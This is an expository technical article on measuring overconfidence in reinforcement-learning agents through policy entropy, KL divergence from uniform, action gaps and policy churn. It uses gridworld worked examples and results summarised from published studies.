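# Policy entropy and action-value sharpness as signs of overconfidence in reinforcement-learning agents

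## Policies, action values and overconfidence

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. It has been used to play video games and control robots, and companies now use it to train language models. A trained agent often strongly favours one action, and it can do so even in situations quite unlike those it met in training. The agent may be generalizing soundly from experience, or its preference may have almost no basis. Measures such as policy entropy, which captures how spread out the action probabilities are, show how strong a preference is but not what it is based on.

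### A maze small enough to work out by hand

A simple example is the grid used for the experiments in *Extrapolation in Gridworld Markov-Decision Processes* (Charniak, 2020). It is seven squares by seven, with a wall around the edge and none inside, which leaves 25 open squares. The agent stands on one open square and a star marks another. At each step the agent moves left, down, right or up, and a move into the wall leaves it where it was.

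The *state* is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, here the positions of the agent and the star. The four moves are the *actions*. After each action the environment returns a number, the *reward*: say 1 for reaching the star and 0 otherwise. One attempt is an *episode*, and it ends when the agent reaches the star or has made 100 moves. The *return* is the total reward from the present step onwards, with later rewards counting for less:

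$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an agent that reaches the star on its sixth move gets a return of $0.9^5$, about 0.59. If it takes eight moves, it gets about 0.48, so discounting gives shorter routes higher returns.

The textbook-length survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) illustrates the extremes of $\gamma$ with a short corridor that has a goal at one end. At $\gamma = 0$, only the move that enters the goal has any value. At $\gamma = 1$, every action in every state has a value of 1 because the agent can always reach the goal eventually, so the values don't indicate which way to go.

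A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state, written $\pi(a|s)$. An *action value* or Q-value, $Q(s,a)$, is the agent's estimate of the return it will get if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its policy. For example, suppose the star is in the top left corner of the open area and the agent is three squares below it and three to the right. Up and left both begin a six-move route, so their correct value is 0.59 for an agent that plays well afterwards. Down and right each add two moves, so their correct value is 0.48.

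### Turning values into choices

A *greedy policy* takes the action with the highest value every time. An *epsilon-greedy* policy does the same except that, with a small probability $\epsilon$, it picks an action uniformly at random. *Softmax* makes the probability of each action depend on its value:

$$\pi(a|s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)/\tau}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q(s,a')/\tau}}$$

Here $\tau$ is the *temperature*. Near zero it makes softmax almost greedy, and a high temperature makes the actions almost equally likely. For the state just described, the rules give these probabilities (the greedy columns assume that the program breaks the tie in favour of up):

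| Move | Q-value | Greedy | Epsilon-greedy, $\epsilon = 0.1$ | Softmax, $\tau = 1$ | Softmax, $\tau = 0.1$ | Softmax, $\tau = 0.02$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0.59 | 1 | 0.925 | 0.264 | 0.377 | 0.498 |
| Left | 0.59 | 0 | 0.025 | 0.264 | 0.377 | 0.498 |
| Down | 0.48 | 0 | 0.025 | 0.236 | 0.123 | 0.002 |
| Right | 0.48 | 0 | 0.025 | 0.236 | 0.123 | 0.002 |

All five policies come from the same four numbers. Under the greedy policy, up looks certain to be better than left, but only because of the tie-break. Epsilon-greedy can mislead in a similar way because it ignores how far apart the values are. In a comparison in *Reinforcement Learning*, epsilon-greedy gives probabilities of 0.05 and 0.95 to two actions with estimates of 4.9 and 5.1, and the same probabilities to two actions with estimates of 1 and 9. Softmax at a temperature of 1 gives the close pair probabilities of 0.45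 and 0.55, and gives the better action of the other pair a probability of almost 1.

### Agents that learn values and agents that learn probabilities

Q-learning is the standard way to learn action values. After each move it nudges the value of the action just taken towards the reward received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state $s'$:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\,\bigl[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\bigr]$$

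where $\eta$ sets the size of the nudge. In the maze, the first value to rise is that of the move that lands on the star. On later visits the value spreads back to the move before it, and so on towards the start. A deep Q-network (DQN) replaces the table of values with a neural network, which can then produce values for states it has never seen, whether or not they are any good.

REINFORCE learns the policy directly. Its network outputs one score per action, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. After an episode, the algorithm makes the actions it took more likely in proportion to the return that followed them. PPO (proximal policy optimization) is a later method in the same family. It also estimates how much better an action was than the policy's average in that state, and it limits how much each update can change the policy.

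A Q-learning agent has no action probabilities beyond its greedy choice until someone picks a rule and a temperature for turning its action values into probabilities. As the table shows, the rule and temperature alone can make the agent look undecided or nearly certain. A REINFORCE or PPO agent learns its action probabilities during training. *Examining Policy Entropy of Reinforcement Learning Agents for Personalization Tasks* (2022) reports drastically different entropy in the two families of agents and attributes most of the difference to their learning objectives. A raw comparison of a DQN agent with a PPO agent therefore reveals little about which has better grounds for its choices.

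### States the agent could never have met

Researchers often test an agent in the environment it was trained in, so they cannot distinguish a general skill from a memorised route. Charniak trained agents on between one and 16 mazes and tested them on ten others, each with the star on a square it had not occupied in any training maze. Because no move can shift the star, every test state was *unreachable*, meaning it could not have occurred in training, although it is valid in the test maze.

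Even in this small world, an agent can miss most states during training. There are 600 ways to place the agent and the star on different squares, but an agent that trains with a single star position can encounter only 24 of them.

Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2024), in *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*, formally define a state as reachable if some policy has a non-zero probability of encountering it during training. The policy the agent ends up with may well never reach that state. Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, divide reachable states into two groups. *On-policy* states are those the agent meets when it follows its learned policy. *Off-policy* states are those it could have met but normally does not, such as a square well away from its usual route to the same star. They exclude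 inputs such as a screen of random pixels, which is not a state of the game, so no agent should be expected to play sensibly from it.

Unreachable states can also be ordinary ones. Weltevrede and colleagues draw their training and test mazes from the same distribution, and the test mazes are new only because the training set is finite.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

Suppose the floor is slippery and one move in ten sends the agent sideways. No amount of practice lets the agent predict which move will slip. Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning*, use the usual term, *aleatoric* uncertainty, for uncertainty that comes from randomness in the world. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from too little experience, and more data would reduce it. Moves in Charniak's maze never slip, so any uncertainty his agents had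 about a new star position was epistemic.

An agent can be uncertain about the right move even when it sees the whole grid, including the star. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot zookeeper whose map unambiguously marks the otter enclosure. After training in a limited number of zoos, the robot will misread some new maps, so the enclosure's location is uncertain to the robot even though the map shows it. Similarly, when the star is on an unfamiliar square, the agent can see it but lacks a reliable way to get from the picture to the right move.

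*Position* (2025), a critique of uncertainty measures for language-model agents, points out that some researchers measure epistemic uncertainty by how much the plausible models disagree, and others by how many plausible models remain. Suppose training has left only two hypotheses, "go to the star" and "go to the top left corner", and the star is in the bottom right corner. The hypotheses disagree completely, so uncertainty is at its highest by the first measure, but it is low by the second because only two hypotheses remain. The loose sense of epistemic uncertainty, uncertainty that more experience would reduce, is enough for most purposes here, but a reported value is hard to interpret without knowing how it was measured.

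An ordinary agent's output does not show this uncertainty. Charpentier and colleagues note that a DQN outputs a single number for each action. An estimate of 0.59 could be based on a thousand visits or on none. Policy networks are no safer, since PPO agents built from standard ReLU networks, a common design, provably give overconfident predictions for sufficiently extreme inputs.

### Sharpness, high values and justified belief

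*Sharpness* is how strongly the action distribution is concentrated on its top action, whether or not that action is right.

A high value estimate does not by itself make a softmax policy sharp. Softmax responds only to the differences between values, so adding 10 to all four leaves every probability unchanged. In the corridor at $\gamma = 1$, all values are as high as they can be and the agent has no preference between actions. Lower values can also produce a sharper policy. If the maze gives a reward of −1 for each move, with no discounting and no prize, the four values in the table become −6, −6, −8 and −8. At a temperature of 1, up and left then share 88% of the probability, compared with 53% before.

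A high action value does not justify the belief that the action is right. Witty and colleagues trained DQNs on Amidar, a game resembling Pac-Man in which the player earns points by traversing the lines of a board. They then made small changes, such as starting the player elsewhere or marking a few lines as already traversed, and compared the network's estimate of each state's value with the return the agent went on to collect. In the unaltered game, the errors were small and fell about equally on either side of zero. In off-policy and unreachable states, the network consistently overestimated the return, and the agent scored worst in the conditions with the largest overestimates. After some of the changes, the agent mostly stood still while the network estimated a high return.

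Three cases from the maze show how sharpness and correctness come apart.

The star is in the top left corner, where it was in training, and the agent is three squares to its right along the top row. Left is the only good move. With correct values and a temperature of 0.02, softmax gives it a probability of 98%, so the policy is both sharp and right.

A policy can be sharp and wrong. Suppose the star moves to the top right corner, one step to the agent's right. The picture has hardly changed, and a network that learned to go by the agent's position will still put 98% on left. Charniak saw essentially this with a Q-learning agent that chose greedily and so was fully sharp everywhere. After training on a single maze, it kept heading for the old star position. It completed all its training games but only 7% of the test games, and almost all the failures ended in a loop. With 16 training mazes,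 he suggests, the agent heads for whichever old goal scores highest, presumably by a small margin, and greedy choice gives that action probability 1 however small the margin is.

**An agent can be indifferent because two actions are equally good.** The table shows such a state. At a temperature of 0.02, the agent splits its probability evenly between up and left. Both moves are optimal, and the agent isn't missing any knowledge, even though the split looks like hesitation. Trained agents often favor one of two equally good moves instead. Charniak measured the gap between the probabilities of two such moves in his REINFORCE agents, where 0 is an even split and 1 means that one move gets all the probability. In a version with the maze's symmetry built into the network, the average gap was between 0.70 and 0.81.

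*Overconfidence* is more sharpness than the agent's success in that kind of situation justifies. The agent that puts 98% on left is overconfident across mazes with new star positions if its top move is good far less than 98% of the time. It is not overconfident when the star is where it was in training, because left is the correct move there. The distribution alone does not show whether the agent is overconfident, because it is the same in both cases.

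Sharpness alone is not a fault. Any finite problem of this kind has at least one deterministic optimal policy, so a fully informed agent could be as sharp as possible without performing any worse. The agent that always moves up when moving left would work equally well is not overconfident, because its choice is always right. An agent on a slippery floor that picks the best move but slides off course is not overconfident either. "Success" has to mean choosing as well as the situation allows, so that bad luck is not mistaken for bad judgement.

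## Measuring how sharp an action distribution is

To measure sharpness, an analyst records the agent's raw outputs in each state, converts them into action probabilities and reduces the probabilities to one number. The raw outputs are action values for a DQN and the network's scores, called *logits*, for a REINFORCE or PPO agent. The analyst then averages the results over a chosen set of states.

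The raw outputs are worth saving because the analyst can use them to repeat the calculation at another temperature or with another measure. A log of greedy actions contains no information about sharpness.

### Entropy and distance from uniform

The entropy of an action distribution $p$ is

$$H(p) = -\sum_a p(a) \log p(a)$$

where an action with zero probability contributes nothing. Entropy is zero when one action has all the probability. It reaches its maximum, $\log|A|$, when all $|A|$ actions are equally likely. Natural logarithms give the answer in nats, so the maximum for four actions is 1.39 nats.

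KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another. The uniform distribution $U$ gives each action a probability of $1/|A|$, so

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\|U) = \sum_a p(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{1/|A|} = \log|A| \sum_a p(a) + \sum_a p(a)\log p(a) = \log|A| - H(p)$$

KL from uniform is therefore the amount by which entropy falls short of its maximum. If the number of actions never changes, the two measures carry the same information, and the only practical difference is that KL, unlike entropy, goes up as the policy gets sharper.

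Swapping the two distributions gives a different quantity:

$$\mathrm{KL}(U\|p) = \sum_a \frac{1}{|A|}\log\frac{1/|A|}{p(a)} = -\log|A| - \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_a \log p(a)$$

The divergence between two distributions can differ a lot depending on the direction in which it is measured. *The Role of Entropy in Guiding a Connection Prover* (2021), which uses these measures to study an automated theorem prover, gives an example with five outcomes. One distribution splits almost all its probability between two outcomes, and the other puts 96% on a single outcome. The divergence is about 1.5 in one direction and 0.6 in the other.

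$\mathrm{KL}(p\|U)$ weights each action by its probability under $p$, so an action the agent almost never takes contributes almost nothing. $\mathrm{KL}(U\|p)$ weights all actions equally, and the logarithm of a tiny probability is a large negative number, so a single very unlikely action can dominate the total. For a greedy policy, $\mathrm{KL}(p\|U)$ is $\log|A|$ and $\mathrm{KL}(U\|p)$ is infinite.

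The direction also matters when KL is part of a training objective. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026), a method for keeping a language model's correct answers varied, penalizes the reverse form, with the uniform distribution covering only correct answers. This form gives every correct answer the same upward push, however rare it is, whereas the forward form's gradient is weighted by current probability and so does little for answers the model rarely gives.

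### A worked example

Suppose an agent's values for four actions are 1.0, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.4. The table shows the measures at two temperatures, and again after someone multiplies every reward in the environment by ten, which turns the values into 10, 8, 8 and 4.

| Measure | Original values, $\tau = 1$ | Original values, $\tau = 0.1$ | Rewards × 10, $\tau = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-action probability | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
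| Entropy (nats) | 1.36 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Entropy as a share of its maximum | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| $\mathrm{KL}(p\|U)$ | 0.02 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| $\mathrm{KL}(U\|p)$ | 0.02 | 1.36 | 1.36 |
| Gap between best and second-best value | 0.2 | 0.2 | 2.0 |

At a temperature of 1 the distribution is nearly uniform and the two KL forms agree. At 0.1 the reverse form is almost twice as large as the forward form, and the worst action, which has a probability of 0.2%, contributes 1.21 of the 1.36 nats.

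If the worst action's value drops from 0.4 to 0 while the temperature stays at 0.1, the agent's behavior barely changes, because it already took this action only about once in 500 choices. $\mathrm{KL}(p\|U)$ rises from 0.71 to 0.72, but $\mathrm{KL}(U\|p)$ rises from 1.36 to 2.35. The forward form is the better measure of how strongly the agent favors its top action, while the reverse form is more useful for checking whether the agent has effectively ruled an action out.

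### Temperature and reward scale

The last two columns of the table have the same probabilities because softmax depends only on the ratio of value to temperature. Multiplying all rewards by ten therefore has the same effect as dividing the temperature by ten. Scaling the rewards this way doesn't change which policy is best or how much the agent has learned, yet $\mathrm{KL}(p\|U)$ rises from 0.02 to 0.71.

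There is a good way to see why this happens. Softmax at temperature $\tau$ gives the distribution that maximizes

$$\sum_a p(a)\,Q(a) - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(p\|U)$$

*When Every Rollout Fails* (2026), which describes a method for training agents on long tasks, proves the version with a temperature of 1. The formula subtracts $\tau$ units of reward for each nat by which the action distribution departs from uniform. At a temperature of 1, this penalty is therefore much larger relative to a win in a game where a win is worth 1 point than in one where it is worth 1,000.

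For a DQN, the choice of temperature can change which of two states looks sharper. Suppose one state has action values of 1.0, 0.95, 0 and 0, and another has 0.3, 0, 0 and 0. At a temperature of 1, $\mathrm{KL}(p\|U)$ is 0.11 in the first state and 0.009 in the second. At 0.05, it is 0.80 in the first and 1.33 in the second. The result at the high temperature mainly reflects the overall spread of the values, while the result at the low one reflects whether the top action has a close rival. An analyst who reports a single temperature should at least check that the conclusion holds at others.

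Scores from different agents are comparable only after normalization. *When Every Rollout Fails* subtracts the mean from a set of estimated returns and divides by their standard deviation before applying softmax. This removes the reward scale, but if it is done separately in each state, it also removes the difference between a state where the choice of action matters and one where it barely does. For example, after standardization, the values 1.0, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.4 have the same $\mathrm{KL}(p\|U)$, 0.28, as the values 1.000, 0.998, 0.998 and 0.994. Dividing all of an agent's values by one number, such as their typical spread across familiar states, avoids this problem.

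The analyst can also base the temperature on how reliable the values are. Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026) study how to get similar policies from separate training runs, and analyze softmax policies whose temperature is proportional to the disagreement between Q-functions. If the values from different runs typically differ by 0.3, a gap of 0.2 between the values of two actions shouldn't produce a strong preference. This temperature should also scale with the rewards, since multiplying them by ten multiplies the disagreement by about ten. However, this method requires several trained agents.

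An easier approach is to compare each agent with itself. The analyst sets each agent's temperature so that its average KL on familiar states matches a common target, then keeps that temperature fixed and measures how KL changes in unfamiliar states. This keeps differences in reward scale from affecting which agent looks sharper.

### Simpler measures

Top-action probability is the easiest measure to explain. *Rogue-Gym* (2019), a test of generalization in randomly generated dungeons, describes a PPO agent trained on only ten levels that gave moving left a probability of 85% at the start of a new dungeon. Moving left made the stairs harder to reach, and the agent later got stuck in a passage. The 85% figure shows how strongly the agent preferred moving left, but not how the other 15% was distributed. In a game with four actions, $\mathrm{KL}(p\|U)$ would be 0.96 if one other action had the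 whole 15% and 0.80 if the other three shared it equally.

The *action gap* is the difference in value between the best and second-best actions. It doesn't require a temperature, but it depends on the reward scale and ignores all but the top two actions. A gap is also hard to interpret without knowing the size of the values around it. In *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015), for example, an agent trained on the Atari game Seaquest had an average gap of about 0.04 and an average state value of about 15. With a gap of 0.04, a softmax policy at a temperature of 1 is only 4% more likely to choose the best action than the second-best, while a greedy policy always chooses the best.

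The learning rule also affects the gap. In *Increasing the Action Gap*, Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues (2015) study rules designed to widen it. One of them, advantage learning, computes the usual target for an action, then subtracts a fraction $\alpha$ of the amount by which that action's value falls short of the best. If the agent stores exact values in a table, this eventually multiplies every shortfall by $1/(1-\alpha)$ and leaves the best value unchanged. With $\alpha = 0.9$, all the gaps in the worked example would become ten times wider, and $\mathrm{KL}(p\|U)$ at a temperature of 1 would rise from 0.02 to 0.71, as it did when the rewards changed.

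*Robust Action Gap Increasing with Clipped Advantage Learning* (2022) reports an even larger difference on a simple chain of states. The average gap was 1.65 with ordinary updates and 163.33 with advantage learning, although both reached the optimal policy.

In 60 Atari games, Bellemare and colleagues found that advantage learning improved the median score by 8.4% over a standard DQN. On states from one episode of Space Invaders, it produced much larger gaps between action values but lower, more realistic value estimates, so the wider gaps are not evidence of overconfidence.

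*Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates* (2015) argues that choosing wrongly between actions of nearly equal value usually matters little, because the chosen action is almost as good as the best one. An action that is far worse will rarely look best by accident. Mistakes matter most when the gap between an action's true value and the best action's is about as large as the error in the estimates. However, the paper adds that errors can spread from one state to another during learning and make even a very poor action look best.

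The true gap also assumes that the agent plays well after its mistake. In the maze example, moving down instead of up lowers the value by only 0.11 because the agent can turn back on the next move. An agent that makes the same mistake at every step never reaches the star and loses the whole 0.59.

### Near-ties and policy churn

One way to expose the near-ties behind a greedy policy is to check whether the greedy action survives a small change to the network.

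Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, compared networks with copies from one update earlier, using states from the agents' stored experience. In a typical DQN playing Atari games, a single update changed the greedy action in about 10% of states, an effect they call *policy churn*. The average was about 9% for DoubleDQN, a variant designed to reduce overestimation, and about 6% for R2D2, a larger agent with a memory. The researchers had asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates it would take to change the greedy action in 10% of states, and the median guess was 1,000.

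Much of this churn was unrelated to improvement at the game. Late in training, after scores had levelled off, the greedy action still changed in about 5% of states per update. At a rate of 10%, the greedy action in the average state would change about a million times over the ten million updates of a full run.

Small gaps between action values partly explain the churn. Advantage learning, which widens these gaps, reduced churn substantially. In Catch, a toy game small enough to compute the correct values exactly, the late changes were concentrated in states where the true gap was zero. If one noisy update can replace the top action, that action's lead was small compared with the noise.

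The competing actions were tied in the network's estimates but could have quite different effects. Schaul and colleagues gave one agent three copies of each of its 18 actions and found that most switches were not between copies of the same action. They think the main cause of churn is the combination of noisy updates and a deep network, in which any update can affect the values of all states and actions.

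Someone testing a DQN can save several versions of the network a few updates apart, run them on the same states, and record how often they agree on the greedy action. This check takes little compute. If the versions often disagree, the greedy policy's certainty comes from the selection rule and not from the values. Agreement is weaker evidence because the versions come from the same training run and can share the same error.

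### When the set of actions changes

In many games, the number of legal actions varies from state to state. The maximum of $\mathrm{KL}(p\|U)$ is 0.69 with two actions and 2.89 with 18, so raw scores from these states are not comparable. The analyst should remove illegal actions and rescale the remaining probabilities before computing the divergence. Otherwise, an agent that has no preference between its two legal moves out of 18 would score 2.20, which looks very sharp.

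Dividing by the maximum gives a score between 0 and 1:

$$\frac{\mathrm{KL}(p\|U)}{\log|A|} = 1 - \frac{H(p)}{\log|A|}$$

States with a single legal action have to be left out, since the formula would divide by zero.

Even this score depends on how many bad actions are available. An agent that splits its probability evenly between two actions scores 0.50 if there are four actions and 0.76 if there are 18. The quantity $e^{H(p)}$, which can be read as the effective number of actions in use, is 2 in both cases, so it is helpful to report alongside the normalized score.

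**Duplicate actions make an agent look less sharp than it is.** In the worked example, at a temperature of 0.1, adding a second copy of the best action lowers the top-action probability from 0.79 to 0.44, $\mathrm{KL}(p\|U)$ from 0.71 to 0.54, and the action gap to zero. But the chance that the agent makes that move rises from 79% to 88%. For a policy network, the analyst should add the probabilities of the copies. For action values, it is better to keep only one copy before applying softmax, because each extra copy gives the move more weight.

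Some actions are duplicates only in certain states. In a corner of the maze, for example, the two moves into the walls have the same effect. In Pong, the only distinct actions are moving up, moving down and doing nothing, regardless of the controller's other buttons.

For continuous actions, such as the force applied to a robot's joint, entropy is replaced by *differential entropy*, which uses an integral instead of a sum. Differential entropy can be negative, and it depends on the units: measuring a movement in centimetres instead of metres adds 4.6 nats. If the actions have fixed limits, KL from the uniform distribution over the allowed range does not depend on the units, because changing them affects both distributions equally. Without limits, there is no uniform distribution to compare with.

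Some modern robot policies produce sample actions but no formula for their probabilities. For these policies, *Lagrangian Perturbation Diffusion Steering* (2026) draws several actions in each state and estimates entropy from the distance between each action and its near neighbors, so tightly clustered actions indicate low entropy.

### Which states to average over

Schaul and colleagues discuss several ways to weight states, including equally, by how often they came up in training, and by how often a fixed policy visits them. Weighting by visits reflects the behavior an observer would see, but if an agent spends 90 of its 100 moves going back and forth between two squares, the average mostly describes those two squares. Weighting all states equally is possible in the maze, which has 600 arrangements of agent and star, but not in a video game.

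The safest way to compare agents is to measure their sharpness on the same fixed list of states. If each agent is measured on the states it visited, a difference in average sharpness may only mean that the agents visited different states. Familiar and unfamiliar states should have separate averages, since a single average could hide a large increase in one group.

Averaging action probabilities across states before computing $\mathrm{KL}(p\|U)$ can understate how sharp a policy is. Suppose an agent with four actions always goes left in half the states and always goes right in the other half. Its KL is 1.39 in every state, the maximum for four actions, but the KL of its averaged action probabilities is only 0.69.

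### Published uses

No published study appears to have applied KL from uniform directly to action values as a test of overconfidence. The closest match is a debugging tool described in *RLInspect* (Kalra, Singh and Jose, 2024). The tool applies softmax to the action values without a temperature setting and computes one minus normalized entropy, which equals $\mathrm{KL}(p\|U)/\log|A|$. It then averages this "action confidence" over a preset list of states.

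Action confidence does not always approach 1 as a well-behaved agent finishes training, although Kalra and colleagues argue that it should. Correct action values are finite, so softmax at a temperature of 1 never puts all the probability on one action. In the maze state with values of 0.59, 0.59, 0.48 and 0.48, a perfectly trained agent would have an action confidence of about 0.001. The measure is more useful for spotting sudden changes within one run. In the paper's example, the confidence of an agent learning to balance a pole dropped after about episode 650, around the time that its network's gradients almost vanished and its rewards became more erratic. The tool does not check whether the confident actions were right.

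*Reducing Reward Dependence in RL Through Adaptive Confidence Discounting* (Satici and Roberts, 2025) uses a similar score to decide when an agent should ask for an expensive reward signal. When confidence is above 0.25, the agent relies on a learned model of the reward instead. In one test environment, a grid, the agent earns 500 for picking up a key and 1,000 for opening a lock, and loses 10 for an ordinary move. The paper also uses softmax without a temperature setting, so a difference of just 10 between two action values makes the higher-valued action about 22,000 times as likely as the other.

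In that environment, the version that relied on action entropy alone reached a median score of 659, compared with 996 for an ordinary DQN and 847 for a version that drew its entropy values at random. It also used no fewer rewards than the DQN. According to the paper, it did poorly because nothing checked the reward model or forced the agent to ask again after a while. The reward scale may also have contributed, but this was not tested. A version that combined action entropy with the reward model's uncertainty reached a median of 997 and needed about half as many rewards as the DQN.

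For continuous actions, Satici and Roberts clip differential entropy to the range from 0 to 10 and rescale it. With a single normally distributed action, clipping at 0 would treat any standard deviation below about 0.24 as complete confidence. They report that entropy stayed within the range in the vast majority of states.

*Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) trains several agents and sums the KL divergence of each one's action distribution from the group's average, rather than from uniform. This sum measures how much the agents disagree, not how sharp their distributions are. If all the agents have the same distribution, with 98% on moving left, the sum is zero even though each agent's KL from uniform is high. Agents can also disagree when none of their distributions is sharp.

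Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Verifier-Free Test-Time Sampling for Vision-Language-Action Models*, use KL to choose between candidate actions for a robot. Their models, which learned by imitating demonstrations, build each action from a sequence of tokens. The system samples four candidates and keeps the one whose token distributions are furthest from a reference, measured by reverse KL. With a uniform reference, this is essentially self-certainty, a score that *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty* (2025) introduced for language models. Jang, Kim and colleagues prefer to use the same model as the reference, with its instructions or the robot's own position data hidden.

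Across 24 simulated kitchen tasks, always taking the most likely token gave a success rate of 42.7%. Choosing among four candidates by KL divergence from a uniform distribution raised it to 46.5%, slightly below the 46.8% from picking the most likely candidate. Replacing the uniform reference with the hidden-input reference gave 48.1% when a temperature of 4 flattened the hidden-input reference, but only 44.3% at a temperature of 1, worse than the uniform reference.

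## Finding out why the distribution is sharp

A sharp distribution can come from good evidence, but training can also produce one without any. Policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE and PPO keep raising the logit of an action that is already more probable than the others, and they tend to concentrate probability on one of several equally good actions. Q-learning takes the maximum of noisy estimates, which makes it overestimate the value of some actions. Each of these effects leaves traces in the training logs if they record more than the reward.

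### Logits that keep growing

Suppose a language model completes the phrase "We had a" and gets a reward of 1 for "wedding" and 0.5 for "party". Both logits start at 0. After each attempt, the algorithm adds the *advantage*, which is the reward minus a baseline, to the logit of the chosen word. In this simple version, the baseline is 0 for the first attempt and the previous reward after that.

| Word chosen | Baseline | Advantage | Logit of "wedding" | Logit of "party" | Probability of "wedding" |
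|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wedding | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.73 |
| Party | 1 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.82 |
| Wedding | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.88 |
| Party | 1 | −0.5 | 1.5 | −1 | 0.92 |
| Wedding | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | −1 | 0.95 |

After two attempts the model has received both rewards and has nothing left to learn, yet every later switch between the words widens the gap by another 0.5. The switches become rarer but never stop, so the probability of "wedding" approaches 1. This would happen even if "party" earned 0.99, but more slowly.

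Even if the baseline were always the exact average reward under the current policy, instead of jumping around, the gap would still grow by $p(1-p)$ per attempt on average, where $p$ is the probability of "wedding". That is 0.25 at the start and about 0.01 once $p$ reaches 0.99. Always choosing "wedding" earns the most, so the algorithm is working as intended, but you can tell almost nothing from the final probability about how much better "wedding" is.

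An *action-conditioned* update instead uses the model's reward estimate for the word it chose as the baseline. The update adds 1 to the logit of "wedding" the first time the model chooses it, and 0.5 to the logit of "party" the first time the model chooses that. After that the estimates are exact, so every advantage is zero and the probability of "wedding" stays at 62%. The sharpness now depends on the size of the reward difference, not on the length of training. But the model keeps choosing the worse word 38% of the time, which would be unacceptable if that word were at all harmful.

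A standard policy-gradient update changes all the logits at once. Li (2025), in *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, derives the changes for a chosen action $c$ and any other action $o$, with step size $\eta$ and advantage $A$:

$$\Delta z_c = \eta(1-P_c)A, \qquad \Delta z_o = -\eta P_o A$$

The overall size of the update is $\eta|A|\sqrt{1-2P_c+\sum_a P_a^2}$. Suppose one action has a probability of 97% and three others have 1% each. Choosing the 97% action gives an update of size $0.035\,\eta|A|$, and choosing one of the others gives $1.39\,\eta|A|$, about 40 times as large.

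Li describes this as self-regulation, because confident choices lead to small adjustments. It also means that one surprising success can shift a confident policy a long way. But the agent tries each rare action only once in 100 attempts, and if none of them does well, the small adjustments towards the favorite action keep adding up.

Rewarding an action can sharpen the policy or spread it out. *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Wang, Xie et al., 2026) shows that a small increase in a single logit lowers entropy if the action's probability is above $e^{-H}$ and raises it if the probability is below. This threshold is one divided by the effective number of actions in use, $e^H$. In the earlier worked example at a temperature of 0.1, the threshold is 0.51. Raising the logit of the top action, whose probability is 0.79, sharpens the policy, and raising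 any other logit spreads it out. A full policy-gradient step also moves the other logits, which changes the threshold but not the general pattern.

*What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?* (2026) gives a more general rule, which it credits to Cui and colleagues (2025). The change in entropy is approximately $-\mathrm{Cov}(\log p_a, \Delta z_a)$, so entropy falls when the largest logit increases go to actions that are already likely. This is the usual case because agents earn most of their rewards with actions they already take often.

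In a log, this process appears as a steady fall in entropy. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training language models by reinforcement learning, describes a search agent whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps as it stopped exploring. Falling entropy alone could also be a sign of learning. It is stronger evidence of overconfidence if the gap between the top two logits grows while success on held-out tasks stays flat.

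Rising entropy can be a bad sign. *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics* (2026) examines unstable language-model runs in which entropy rose sharply as reward began to collapse. Suppressing the tokens with the largest predicted entropy increases made training more stable, while suppressing those with the largest predicted decreases made reward collapse sooner.

### Ties that training breaks

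Charniak's agents that had trained on more mazes showed a stronger preference between equally good moves. The table gives the average gap in probability, or imbalance, with and without an entropy term in the training objective. It also shows how the agents did in mazes with new star positions.

| Training mazes | Imbalance, without → with entropy term | Test games completed | Moves above the minimum |
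|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.81 → 0.65 | 100% → 100% | 0.14 → 0.28 |
| 8 | 0.80 → 0.67 | 100% → 100% | 0.23 → 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.76 → 0.61 | 97% → 100% | 1.06 → 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.73 → 0.59 | 91% → 96% | 1.05 → 1.62 |
| 1 | 0.70 → 0.54 | 89% → 94% | 1.49 → 3.39 |

If the two moves share all the probability, an imbalance of 0.81 means a split of about 90 to 10. Splits drawn uniformly at random would have an average imbalance of 0.5, so even with the entropy term the agents' splits were more lopsided than chance. The term helped agents trained on few mazes finish more games, but in four of the five rows it also made their routes longer. The term was a simplified entropy bonus that penalized the highest action probability, with a weight that started at 0.25 and shrank by 1% per epoch.

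REINFORCE can come to favour one of two moves even when both earn a reward of 1. With no baseline and an even split, each update shifts the gap between the logits by $\eta$ towards the move the agent made. At a split of 99 to 1, choosing the likely move shifts the gap by only $0.02\,\eta$, while choosing the other move shifts it back by $1.98\,\eta$. The average change is zero at any split, but the gap moves so slowly at the extremes that the policy spends most of its time near one of them.

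When some answers are wrong, training also systematically favors the most common correct answer. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common method for training language models, samples several answers to the same question and computes each answer's advantage by comparing its reward with the group's average. All the correct answers in a group get the same advantage, so the one sampled most often gets the largest total push.

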